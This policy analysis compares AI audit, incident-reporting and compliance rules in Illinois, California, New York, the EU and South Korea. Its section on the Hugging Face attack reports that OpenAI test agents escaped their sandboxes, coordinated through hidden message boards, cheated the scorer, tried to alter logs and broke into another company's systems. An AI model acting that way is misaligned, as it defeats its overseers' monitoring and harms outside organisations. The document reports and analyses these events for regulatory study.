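Illinois is the first state to require large developers to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance with the rules on frameworks, transparency reports and related duties. The requirement takes effect on 1 January 2028. Latham & Watkins note that California and New York have no comparable requirement. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) suggests that regulation may be moving from disclosure to verification.

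The auditor can see the unredacted documents and other materials reasonably necessary for the audit, though the developer may require auditors to read them on its premises and take no copies. The audit report must state whether the developer has substantially complied, explain any material deviations, and assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether senior staff have real power to carry out the framework. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy. The state also normally receives a redacted copy, so its position is weaker than the AI Office's in this respect.

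Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor still has some reason to be lenient, because the developer chooses the auditor and can choose a different one next year. The Act also doesn't require developers to change auditors after a fixed period.

Investigators may also depend on the company they are investigating for computing. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, METR's investigation used about $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models, which OpenAI provided free, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*. The investigators worked with a model from the same family as the one in the attack. If the two models shared a blind spot, the investigation could have missed something. A company that pays for the computing could also limit how much investigators get. The arrangement isn't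 evidence that METR went easy on OpenAI, and a small nonprofit could hardly have paid the bill itself.

California's SB 813, which Governor Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, regulates who may verify AI but does not require anyone to undergo verification. According to the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency has until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for "independent verification organisations". It must consider their technical expertise, conflicts of interest and independence from the companies they assess. The organisations may charge market rates. The agency must also convene working groups on standards, with safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. These engineers know the technology best, but they also have an interest in standards that their employers already meet.

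Sen. Jerry McNerney's office describes the scheme as voluntary in *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, and the statute states that no developer has to hire a verifier. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive.

An earlier version of SB 813 gave developers a strong reason to take part. If a certified model injured someone, the court would have presumed that the developer took reasonable care unless the victim showed otherwise. Under the final version, an audit is relevant to such a case but doesn't settle it. Dropping the presumption was probably right, because developers would have looked for the most lenient certifier and victims would have suffered for it. But companies now have little reason to volunteer. Illinois's rules may give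 them one, since California must try to let companies reuse audits commissioned under similar rules.

At the US federal level, there are only voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). No court can enforce the accord.

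Earlier that month Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had committed his company to embedding third-party evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. An embedded evaluator could watch the argument about the extra month of testing as it happened, whereas a yearly auditor would read about it afterwards. But a company that grants access voluntarily can withdraw it, and is most likely to do so when the evaluator has found something serious.

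### What can an auditor verify?

Illinois tells auditors to follow generally accepted auditing standards. Those standards cover how to gather evidence and stay independent. They don't cover how many practice networks an AI agent may break into, and no other agreed standard does either. The harmonised standards in preparation for the EU are for high-risk systems, NIST's guidance on misuse is an unfinished draft, and ISO/IEC 42001 concerns the management system. The auditor therefore has to compare the developer with its own framework. For the vulnerability-finding agent, some claims would be much easier to audit than others:

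| Claim by the developer | What the auditor can do | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| "We tested the agent before release" | Check dated logs and the version tested | Whether the tests were hard enough |
| "It completed three of ten attacks" | Read the records or repeat the test | Whether better elicitation would have raised the score |
| "The chief risk officer can delay a release" | Interview staff and look for a case in which it happened | Whether the officer would dare to do it again |
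| "The filter is adequate" | Check that the company tested and reviewed it | What counts as adequate |
| "The remaining risk is acceptable" | Check that the company applied its own criteria | Whether the criteria are any good |

The top rows are still worth auditing. An auditor could find that the company tested an earlier version of the agent, or that nobody has ever delayed a release, and no published framework would reveal either. The requirement to assess the power of senior staff may be the most useful part of the Illinois audit, because outsiders can't observe their power at all.

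However, auditing a company against its own promises rewards vague promises. Suppose one developer promises to run 40 attacks on each new model and runs only 35, while another promises to "conduct testing as appropriate" and runs five. The auditor has to consider whether the first developer has deviated from its framework, but will struggle to find any breach by the second. Developers will notice this and make their frameworks vaguer. The law allows them to do so if they publish and justify material changes, so the public could at least see the standards weaken.

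Anthropic's policy before 2026 promised roughly annual outside reviews but limited them to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". One argument for this limit is that when experts disagree about how much risk is acceptable, an auditor who rules on it only adds another opinion, and may claim more authority for it than the evidence supports. It's better for auditors to report facts they can establish and leave legislators or regulators to decide how much risk is acceptable, provided they eventually do.

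Until they do, auditors could at least list the promises that were too vague to test. Illinois doesn't require such a list, but it does require the auditor to describe the audit's method and the information reviewed, and the list would fit there. If a framework contained 30 untestable promises, the developer would then have to publish that number in a report signed by the lead auditor.

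## Monitoring after release and reporting incidents

Somebody may find a way past the agent's filter a month after a yearly audit, so the developer has to keep monitoring the model while customers use it. If the model contributes to serious harm, the developer may also have to tell a public authority within days. These reporting duties are recent, and only China and the EU had adopted them for general-purpose AI by July 2025, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025).

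### What a developer watches

Measure 3.5 of the Code covers monitoring after release. Its main purpose is to find out whether a risk the developer accepted has become unacceptable. Samwald and colleagues give eleven example methods, including feedback forms, anonymous reporting channels, payments to people who find flaws, searches of public forums and known malware, and privacy-preserving analysis of usage records. A developer that builds its own products on the model must also monitor the model in those products.

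For the vulnerability-finding agent, monitoring might produce findings like these:

| Source | Possible finding | What it puts in doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Usage records | Thirty new accounts submit the code of the same remote-access program in one week | The estimated number of attackers |
| User reports | A customer finds the same weakness in the agent's repairs to three products | The assessment of faulty repairs |
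| Outside research | A university team doubles the agent's success rate with better scaffolding | The test results |
| Near miss | The agent writes a working exploit for a criminal, and only the last of several checks stops it | The estimated strength of the safeguards |

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but didn't. Near misses deserve as much attention as accidents, because they can expose the same weaknesses before anybody gets hurt.

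After a finding, the developer can re-examine one risk or repeat the full assessment, starting with risk identification. The Code requires the full assessment whenever a finding is serious enough to require updating the Model Report. In the invented case, the developer assumed that its safeguards removed 80% of the added harm. Suppose staff review 50 attempts at misuse and find that the safeguards stopped only 30. If the safeguards also remove only 60% of the harm, the agent exceeds the developer's tolerance even before the safety margin is added. The safeguards could be less effective than this review suggests, since staff can review only the attempts they noticed.

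One developer's incident may also oblige its competitors to reassess their own models, because the Code's examples of grounds for updating an assessment include serious incidents and near misses involving "a similar model". Those competitors only have to finish within a "reasonable amount of time", which could mean weeks or months.

Independent evaluators may find problems that staff overlook or would prefer not to find. The developer must give enough of them free access to the model's most capable version on the market, the matching version with the fewest safeguards, and the model's written reasoning, if available. This requirement doesn't apply if the model counts as similarly safe or safer. The developer may not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, such as not deliberately disrupting the service, and normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30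 business days.

The Korean guidelines put more emphasis on preparing to respond to incidents. According to Eichen, developers should define in advance what counts as a safety incident and watch continuously for early warning signs. They also need a dedicated response team that is independent of the company's business interests, and everyone who works on the system should be trained in the procedures.

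### Which events developers must report

Under the AI Act, a serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to at least one of these results:

- death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- infringement of EU rules that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

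The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined. The Commission's draft guidance on serious incidents (European Commission, 2025) covers only high-risk AI systems and explicitly excludes reports on general-purpose models with systemic risk.

Under the Act, a cyberattack counts only if it leads to one of the listed results, for example by exposing personal data or destroying valuable property. The Code is clearer, because it sets a reporting deadline for any "serious cybersecurity breach", including cyberattacks and cases where a model copies its own weights out of the company.

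California's SB 53 covers fewer events. In AGORA's copy of the text, a "critical safety incident" can be harm from stolen or altered weights, harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, or a loss of control that causes death or injury. It can also be a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to elicit it and demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. New York's final law follows California's closely, so it probably covers similar events.

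Korea's guidelines define an incident most broadly, as an event with a significant impact on life, safety, fundamental rights or public safety. Eichen's examples include illegal outputs, unintended exposure of sensitive information, major malfunctions and loss of control. The scope of this definition depends largely on how MSIT interprets "significant".

### How quickly they must report

| Rule | Event | First report | Later reports |
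|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | Update at least every four weeks until resolved; final report within 60 days of resolution |
| EU Code | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | Same |
| EU Code | Death | 10 days | Same |
| EU Code | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental-rights rules | 15 days | Same |
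| California | Critical safety incident | 15 days | Optional amended report |
| California | Critical safety incident with an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours | Same |
| New York, from 2027 | Safety incident | 72 hours | Not compared here |
| Korea (guidelines) | Safety incident | 24 hours | Response report within 7 days, resolution report within 15 days |

The Code's deadlines start on the day the developer knows or reasonably suspects that its model was involved in an incident. California's 15-day deadline starts when the developer discovers the incident. The developer sends the ordinary report to the state's Office of Emergency Services, but sends the 24-hour notice to whichever authority is appropriate for the emergency, such as the police.

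Companies have ten days to report a death, twice as long as they have to report a cybersecurity breach. A likely reason is that a breach can still be spreading, so an early warning gives other companies a chance to protect themselves. But a death can also be the first of several, and ten days is a long time if the model is still giving other people the same advice.

The Code's initial report covers the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model, the evidence of the model's involvement, the developer's response, and any action the developer recommends to the authorities. An analysis of the root cause and any related near misses can follow. This order is sensible because a developer is unlikely to be able to fully explain a complicated failure in two days. Reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing. The developer must keep the records for at least five years. The Commission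 published a form for these reports on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could find and exploit software flaws. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already use in a version with more safeguards. The other was a highly persistent research model that the company did not intend to release. Agents based on both models worked in sandboxes, closed environments meant to keep them off the internet.

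The agents got out through flaws in Artifactory, a service that supplied them with software packages. They inferred that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, might hold solutions to their test. OpenAI's technical report gives this sequence:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Agents start leaving one another notes in Artifactory |
| 26 May | Agents use a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet; around this time an internal team notices an agent using the notes and going online |
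| 27 June | An alert leads security staff to the cyber test, but they advise that it need not stop |
| 5 July | Staff find that somebody has taken administrator control of Artifactory, and take it offline |
| 7 July | Cyber tests resume |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 19 July | Another alert prompts an investigation at OpenAI |
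| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its agents were probably responsible and informs Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses the incident publicly |

The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, took credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. The research model did most of this, but a GPT-5.6 agent also ran code on one of the workers, and another copied data from a private dataset into a public one.

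OpenAI let outside investigators examine the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes an investigation based on six days at the company's premises. In a summary, Greenblatt writes that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used the unsanctioned message board between 7 and 13 July. Within four hours they developed a cheat that worked on the whole test. They then spent days trying to trick the scoring system into accepting it, and also tried to tamper with logs. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, according to the local news site Mission Local.

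If a reporting duty applied and the time limit ran from 20 July, the first deadlines would have been as follows. These dates come from an analysis of the rules, not from findings by any authority.

| Rule | First deadline | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Korea, 24 hours | 21 July | Whether the rules cover an unreleased model and an attack outside Korea |
| EU Code, 5 days | 25 July | Whether the duty covers internal testing |
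| California, 15 days | 4 August | Whether the harm was serious enough |

New York's 72 hours would have ended on 23 July, but its law doesn't take effect until 2027.

In the EU, the attack easily fits the Code's category of a serious cybersecurity breach. It is harder to say whether the rules cover testing. The Code applies throughout a model's life, including development, but the underlying Act may not. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that Article 55 applies once a model is on the market, and OpenAI never released the research model. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers also read the Act's research exemption as covering testing.

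That argument is weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, because it was already on sale. Removing filters doesn't obviously make it a different model, though OpenAI could reply that the version under test had fewer safeguards than the one customers used. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the incident was reportable but future ones may not be. If only the research model had taken part, the case for a duty to report would have been much weaker, although Hugging Face would have suffered nearly the same harm.

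The EU's reporting duty more easily covers incidents outside its territory. The duty arises from offering the model on the European market, and the definition of a serious incident doesn't require the victim to be in Europe.

California's law is clearly meant to cover internal incidents, since the state's form includes a question about whether an incident was "associated with internal use of a frontier model", and the harm doesn't have to happen in California. But nobody is known to have died or been injured, and there is no sign of $1 billion in damage. The deception clause is the most plausible basis for a duty to report, because agents tried to fool the scorer and alter logs in a test of hacking, not deception. A regulator would still have to find a materially increased catastrophic risk. Mission Local reports that Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told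 a hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting.

In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) use the case to argue for better information-sharing requirements. OpenAI itself asked California to strengthen SB 53 about a month after the attack (Fortune, 2026).

Korea's guidelines list loss of control as an example of a safety incident. But a developer is someone who develops *and provides* AI, so the rules may not cover a model that never left the company. GPT-5.6 Sol is again a better basis for a duty than such a model, if it meets the three conditions for high-performance AI. The effect on Korean users of Hugging Face might be enough to bring a foreign developer under the Act, though the link is indirect.

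Commission officials said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had broken into three other organisations, had each told them about their incidents before the public knew, according to a Reuters report in The Financial Express. For OpenAI, that means by 21 July, four days before the Code's deadline. The officials' statement doesn't show whether OpenAI's first contact included the seven points required in an initial report. Constantin, citing Euronews, writes that both companies volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information.

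### When nobody notices

A reporting deadline that starts when a developer becomes aware of an incident doesn't ensure that the developer will notice it. OpenAI linked the attack on Hugging Face to its own agents a week after the break-in ended. By then Hugging Face had already detected the intrusion, stopped it and reported it to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

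Earlier warnings could have started the Code's five-day reporting period sooner. On 5 July OpenAI's staff found an administrator-level compromise of Artifactory, about a week after colleagues had traced suspicious activity there to the cyber test. If that was a serious cybersecurity breach, and if staff had reason to suspect the agents, the period would have ended on 10 July, the day before the break-in at Hugging Face began. Damage to one internal service was probably not serious enough. But a rule on near misses would have required OpenAI to explain the message board while there was still time to shut it down. OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand the board's significance.

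An earlier incident took longer to become public. Between 11 May and 2 July, thousands of agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems used DseWiki, a German site for software developers, as a noticeboard. Four outside researchers counted 14,666 changes by 3,103 agents, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026). OpenAI confirmed the incident on 5 September. The Next Web, citing Reuters, reports that the company's leaders had known for weeks. A Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report but would not say when, so outsiders can't tell whether it was on time.

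The case of an Australian Medicare portal, part of the country's public health insurance system, involved two delays. The access took place in June and was discovered in August, more than a month later. The government received notice on 10 September, at least ten days after the discovery. A reporting deadline of 24 hours or five days would have shortened the second delay, but only better monitoring could have shortened the first.

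A reporting deadline that runs from when a developer becomes aware of an incident also gives a careless company more time than a careful one. The Code reduces this problem by requiring developers to look for incidents in sources such as police reports, news, social media and research papers, and to make it easy for users and other companies to report them. Authorities could go further by asking when a reasonably careful developer would have noticed the incident. The initial report under the Code already gives the incident's start date, so if the AI Office also recorded when each developer became aware, the office could measure how long detection takes and ask the slowest companies why.

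Reporting rules still leave a gap for harmless misbehaviour. Nobody has shown measurable damage from the German wiki episode, and The Next Web notes that such a case has no obvious reporting deadline. Companies can report these cases voluntarily, but they won't always do so. In September a Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that OpenAI had not formally reported a newly discovered incident known as "RubyGems", although the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). The article adds that the law isn't entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it.

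### What happens to a report

The AI Office can use an incident report to question the developer's risk assessment, ask for documents and check whether the promised corrections are adequate. Its enforcement powers began only in August, after the Hugging Face attack. The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said in October that the Office had requested information on security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models, according to Constantin.

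Most of these investigations still rely on the developer's account of its own failure. METR has called for independent root-cause investigations to examine, for example, whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour. The Decoder reports that METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, and narrower ones to establish the basic facts sooner. The Code's staged reports would suit that timetable, but the Code leaves the root-cause analysis to the developer.

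In California, the Office of Emergency Services must review every incident report from a frontier developer and may review reports from the public. Under the statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, the Office or the Attorney General may pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies after considering trade secrets and security. The reports are exempt from public-records requests. From 2027, the Office must publish anonymised, combined information about incidents every year. If only two or three companies report, the Office may struggle to publish even anonymised figures without revealing which companies they describe, so the public may learn very little.

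California's list of recipients does not include foreign authorities. Under the Code, developers report to the AI Office and, where applicable, to national authorities in the EU. Article 78 of the AI Act lets the Commission exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU, but only under agreements that protect it. Korean developers report to MSIT. EU and Korean authorities may therefore not learn of a serious flaw that a developer reports in California, even if companies in the EU and Korea use the same model. Developers could avoid this by sending one initial report to all the authorities, since the Code's seven points already cover most of what California's form requires.

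## How Korea's guidance combines EU and US standards, and how far the regimes align

A developer can send much the same incident report to authorities in the EU, California and South Korea because it is a short list of facts. A full risk assessment is harder to reuse because each government has its own list of risks, timetable and readers. In South Korea, the ministry had still not finished the most detailed binding rules in August 2026.

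### Four layers of Korean rules

Baker Botts describes the Korean rules as a hierarchy in which each layer makes the one above it more specific. The National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act, a presidential decree implements it, the ministry's notices add detail, and the ministry's guidelines provide methods and forms for applying the notices.

| Layer | Status | Force | What it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
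| AI Basic Act, Article 32 | In force since 22 January 2026 | Binding | The duty to identify and reduce risks and prepare for accidents |
| Enforcement Decree | In force with the Act | Binding | Scope, thresholds and procedures |
| Notice on carrying out the safety duty | Still a draft on 24 August 2026 | Binding once final | How to assess risks, what to submit and when |
| Guideline on safety assurance | Released 22 January 2026, open to revision | Reference only | Methods, examples and forms |

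The guideline came out at least seven months before the final version of the notice it explains, which is an odd order. A developer that takes 48 hours to report a safety incident instead of 24 has departed from the guideline. At least until the notice is final, the developer has also broken the law only if the Act or the decree contains the same deadline. A presidential decree is law, so Eichen is right to describe the guidelines as interpretive and not legally binding, but wrong to describe the decree that way.

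The Act may also change. The Ministry of Science and ICT (2026) lists a text, No. 21311, dated 20 January 2026, two days before the Act took effect, and a working group has since been looking for improvements. BSA (2026) argues that a binding notice now would pre-empt the group's work and make companies prepare for duties that might not last. The complaint is fair for companies that would have to build their procedures twice. But the Act had been in force for seven months when BSA wrote, and much of the detail on how to assess a frontier model remains optional while the notice is a draft.

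The deadlines for incident reports seem to have changed the most between the drafts of September 2025 and the final guideline. Baker Botts reports that the drafts already called for initial and follow-up reports, but gives only one deadline for them, seven days after a serious incident. Eichen lists three deadlines in the final rules, the first within a day. Under the drafts, developers would also file their results every year after the first submission. Eichen doesn't mention a yearly filing, but says developers are to update their assessments every quarter.

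The wording on which risks count may also have changed. According to Bae, Kim & Lee, the draft notice limited "risk" to technically foreseeable cases, whereas Digital Policy Alert writes that the final guideline covers "reasonably foreseeable" ones, which is broader. For example, a developer could reasonably foresee that customers will stop reading the vulnerability-finding agent's repairs, but could argue that this is not technically foreseeable. However, the two summaries describe different documents, and the difference in wording may come only from translation.

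### What the guideline takes from abroad

The best evidence that the guideline borrows from abroad is one line by Bae, Kim & Lee, which says the draft's advice on risk refers to EU and US standards. That line doesn't name the standards, and neither does Digital Policy Alert's summary of the final guideline or Eichen's longer account.

Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Science and Information and Communication Technology released guidelines on obligations* records that, on the same day in January, the ministry released a guideline for high-impact AI, the systems that Korean law picks out by field of use. This is the wrong document for judging how Korea's frontier AI guidance combines EU and US standards, but it can easily be mistaken for the right one because it names its sources. The Ministry of Science and ICT's *고영향 인공지능 사업자 책무 가이드라인* lists three main references: a guide to trustworthy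 AI from the Telecommunications Technology Association (TTA), a Korean standards body; NIST's AI Risk Management Framework; and the EU AI Act.

It uses the Korean guide because it suits domestic industry, the NIST framework because it applies to every kind of AI and companies can adapt it, and the AI Act because it helps Korean companies prepare for rules they will meet abroad. Its tables match the Korean duties to provisions in the three documents. For the risk management plan, they cite NIST's Govern 1.3, on fitting the amount of risk management to the organisation's risk tolerance, and Article 9 of the AI Act.

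Article 9 sets the risk management rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The tables don't cite Article 55, which applies to frontier models. Anyone who assumed that the frontier guideline uses the same references would link it to the wrong part of EU law.

For the frontier guideline, outsiders have to rely mainly on resemblance:

| Korean rule | Closest foreign rule | Difference |
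|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP | California's SB 53 and the revoked Executive Order 14110 | Korea adds two conditions |
| Theoretical, statistical and hardware-log methods of estimating compute (draft) | The European Commission's two methods, from the model's design or from its hardware | The statistical method has no clear EU counterpart |
| Modifying at least a third of the parameters can shift responsibility | The Commission's third of the original compute | Same fraction, different quantity |
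| Assessment by a group independent of development, business and marketing | The Code's separation of risk monitoring from research and product | Korea applies it to the assessment itself |
| First incident report within 24 hours | California's 24-hour notice | California's applies only to imminent danger to life or limb |

Some of these similarities are weak evidence of borrowing. The Korean drafters could, for example, have found the analysis of risks by severity and likelihood in almost any risk standard. The fraction of one third is better evidence, because two groups of officials are unlikely to have picked it independently for the same purpose. If Eichen's description is accurate, the Korean drafters also made a slight mistake in borrowing it, because a share of the parameters is a much poorer guide than a share of the compute to how far a model has changed.

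The Commission published the Code ten weeks before the Korean draft appeared, so the drafters could have used it. Governor Newsom signed SB 53 after the draft appeared but almost four months before the final guideline, so California's 24-hour notice could have influenced the guideline's 24-hour deadline. Nothing in the published summaries confirms this.

Korea's guideline seems to lack several of the Code's requirements. Eichen's summary mentions no safety margin, independent external evaluators, risk tiers fixed in advance, or level of attacker against whom a developer must protect the weights. A summary can leave things out, but it would be strange for it to omit all four if the guideline treated them at length. The drafters may have adopted the Code's order of work without most of its demanding requirements.

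In July 2026 the Korea AI Safety Institute, a government-funded research body, published an annotated Korean translation of the Code, which gives Korean officials a more convenient source, according to its *EU 인공지능법 범용인공지능(GPAI) 실천강령(CoP) 한글 안내서 발간* (2026). The translation came too late to influence the January guideline, but it could still influence the unfinished notice. In *Guidebook to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, Chio, Song and colleagues offer it as a baseline from which Korean laws and guidelines could develop in harmony with international rules. They add that it isn't an official position, and that the EU and Korean systems still differ in definitions, scope and application.

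### Four ways to align

The easiest way for a government to align its rules with another's is to copy the text, because this doesn't need the other side's agreement. But copied terms can change meaning in the new rules. A footnote in Chio and colleagues' guidebook describes systemic risk as a structural risk to society that arises from accumulated effects or interactions, not from a single accident. The AI Act's definition does not limit systemic risk in this way.

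The difference would matter for the company with the vulnerability-finding agent. Suppose four criminals use the agent to attack 60 water companies in one weekend. The AI Act's definition can cover this attack. A Korean lawyer who relied on the footnote might exclude the attack as a single accident, but include the faulty repairs that slowly put the same weakness into thousands of products. SB 53 has the opposite limit and counts only harm from a single incident. The three regimes could therefore treat both the attack and the repairs differently, even if their terms are the same in translation.

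California also has a second method, which leaves the choice of standards to the developer. Under SB 53, a large developer's published framework must describe how the company incorporates national standards, international standards and industry best practice. A company could answer that it follows the Code and explain where it departs from it. The state doesn't have to decide which standard is best or rewrite its law when a better one appears. However, a company can name a respected standard and use very little of it, and few readers will compare the framework with the standard line by line to check.

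Governments can go further and accept one filing in place of another. SB 53 allows California's Office of Emergency Services to designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document on incident reporting if its requirements are at least substantially equivalent to the state's. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal rule, and the state treats the developer as compliant as long as it does. The federal rule doesn't have to require that reports be sent to California. There has been little to designate so far, because the federal commitments of September 2026 are voluntary and concern controls and audits. The power also doesn't extend to foreign rules, so a report filed with the EU can't replace one owed to California.

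Korean law has something similar, though only for high-impact AI. Under Article 34, an operator that has taken equivalent measures under certain other statutes counts as having taken the Korean ones. Eichen writes that companies can also reuse a fundamental-rights assessment from the EU AI Act or documents for the ISO/IEC 42001 management standard, and that the ministry is working out how to recognise particular frameworks. He describes no such arrangement for frontier models.

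The most thorough method is a common standard that all the governments adopt. Article 56 of the AI Act requires the AI Office to take international approaches into account when it encourages codes of practice, and the Code's chairs hoped that their text would become a starting point for global standards. But no existing international standard specifies how to test a frontier model for offensive cyber capabilities or how much risk to accept afterwards, and a committee would struggle to write one while experts still disagree about both.

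Several organisations publish aids that support all four methods. NIST has issued crosswalks, which are tables that match parts of its framework to parts of other documents, including ISO/IEC 42001 and guidance from Singapore and Japan. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, opens each step of its due diligence guidance for responsible AI with a list of related provisions in other frameworks. A company can use a crosswalk to find the Korean duty that corresponds to a NIST task, but the ministry doesn't have to accept the NIST work as proof of compliance.

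The OECD also runs a reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process code of conduct, which the G7 countries agreed in 2023 for developers of advanced AI. Companies answer one questionnaire, covering subjects such as risk identification and incident management, and the OECD publishes the answers. This is the nearest thing to a single international filing, but it is voluntary, and even good answers don't meet any duty under EU, Californian or Korean law.

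The Korean guideline uses only the first of the four methods, and only in part. It draws on foreign standards for the order of the work and some of its content. According to Eichen, a frontier developer still has to make a separate submission in Korea, even if the AI Office already has a longer file on the same model.

### One file for three governments

Suppose the company behind the vulnerability-finding agent trains a larger model with 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. It earns €10 billion a year, sells the model in Europe, California and Korea, and accepts that the model meets the two further Korean conditions. The compliance team wants to write one file for all three jurisdictions. They start with the Code's Model Report, since it's the longest, and check each part against the other two sets of rules.

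In the table, "same" means the three rules require the same thing. "Compatible" means they differ, but one version can satisfy them all. "Conflicting" means no single version can satisfy them all.

| Part of the file | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Order of the work | Same | All three have the developer find risks, assess them and reduce them |
| Compute estimate | Compatible | All count total operations, but the EU includes more, so the team lists each component separately |
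| List of risks | Compatible | The team adds bias and errors for Korea to the Code's four fixed risks |
| Model tests | Compatible | Tests that meet the Code's standard include the red-teaming that Korea asks for |
| Decision on acceptability | Compatible | The Code's rule is the strictest, and the team can discuss the five Korean factors within it |
| Assessment team | Compatible | The team must be independent enough for Korea |
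| Check after adding safeguards | Compatible | The Code's return to identification includes the repeated assessment that Korea requires |
| Updates | Compatible | A quarterly cycle covers the routine updates, with extra ones when the risk changes |
| First filing | Compatible | The team works to whichever deadline comes first |
| Incident reports | Compatible | A first report within 24 hours is early enough for everybody |
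| Confidentiality | Conflicting | The AI Office needs the unredacted text, while California requires publication |

Most rows are compatible only because the company follows the strictest rule each time, which is burdensome. For example, suppose 12 people assess the model and eight of them work for the head of research. This might be acceptable under the Code if the chief risk officer supervises them, but not under the Korean guideline, which requires the group to be independent of the development team. The company could move the eight to another department, or let them run the tests and leave the assessment to the other four. Either way, it would be reorganising its staff worldwide to satisfy a non-binding Korean guideline.

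The first filings may also be due at different times. Korean developers submit their results within three months of determining that a model meets the criteria. If the team determines on 1 May that the model has passed the compute threshold, the Korean filing is due on 1 August. If release is planned for 1 September, the Korean filing is due a month before the Model Report, when the final tests may not be finished. The team would then have to send the ministry an early version and correct it later, unless the ministry counts the three months from a later point, such as the model's release.

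The team can resolve the conflict over confidentiality by writing one master file and publishing a redacted copy. SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security or public safety, as long as they explain the redactions and keep the full text for five years. The team would then have two versions to maintain, but this approach still saves much of the work.

Incentives are a more serious obstacle, which the table doesn't show. California penalises a large developer for failing to follow its own published framework. Suppose a company's framework for the AI Office promises the board a monthly briefing on cyber risk, and the company misses two of them. In the EU, it would have to list and explain both failures in its yearly review. If it had published the same promise in California, the Attorney General might treat them as two violations, with a penalty of up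 to $1 million each. A cautious lawyer will advise the company to publish a less detailed framework in California than the one it sends to the AI Office.

SB 53 limits how far the two texts can differ, because it also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how the company manages catastrophic risk. But leaving out the monthly briefing wouldn't be misleading. The rules therefore give the company a reason to keep separate files even where their requirements are compatible.

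How much would a single file save? Suppose that thorough testing costs €5 million and writing each file costs €200,000:

| Approach | Tests | Files | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate tests and files for each government | €15 million | €0.6 million | €15.6 million |
| Shared tests, three files | €5 million | €0.6 million | €5.6 million |
| Shared tests, one file | €5 million | €0.2 million | €5.2 million |

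The figures are invented, but tests will normally cost far more than the documents that describe them. Nearly all the saving comes from using the same evidence three times, and none of the rules prevents this today. Moving to a single document saves another €400,000. Harmonising the forms is therefore worthwhile, but agreeing on which tests count would matter much more.

### What non-compliance costs

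The three regimes differ far more in their penalties than in their procedures.

| | Enforcer | Maximum fine | Power over the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | European Commission, through the AI Office | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Can require safeguards, or have the provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model |
| California | Attorney General | $1 million per violation | None under SB 53 |
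| South Korea | MSIT | KRW 30 million (about $20,000) | Corrective orders, including suspension of a service |

For the hypothetical company, the maximum EU penalty is €300 million. The maximum is about an hour's earnings for one violation in California and roughly a minute's earnings in Korea. Once the RAISE Act takes effect in 2027, New York's maximum will be closer to California's, at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

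The Commission can fine a provider for breaking its duties intentionally or negligently, and also for obstructing the investigation. This strengthens its requests for information, such as those to OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents involving their models, because it can fine a company for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers whatever the Office eventually concludes about the incidents. When it sets the amount of a fine, the Commission also takes into account the company's commitments under the Code, so signing is of some use even after something has gone wrong.

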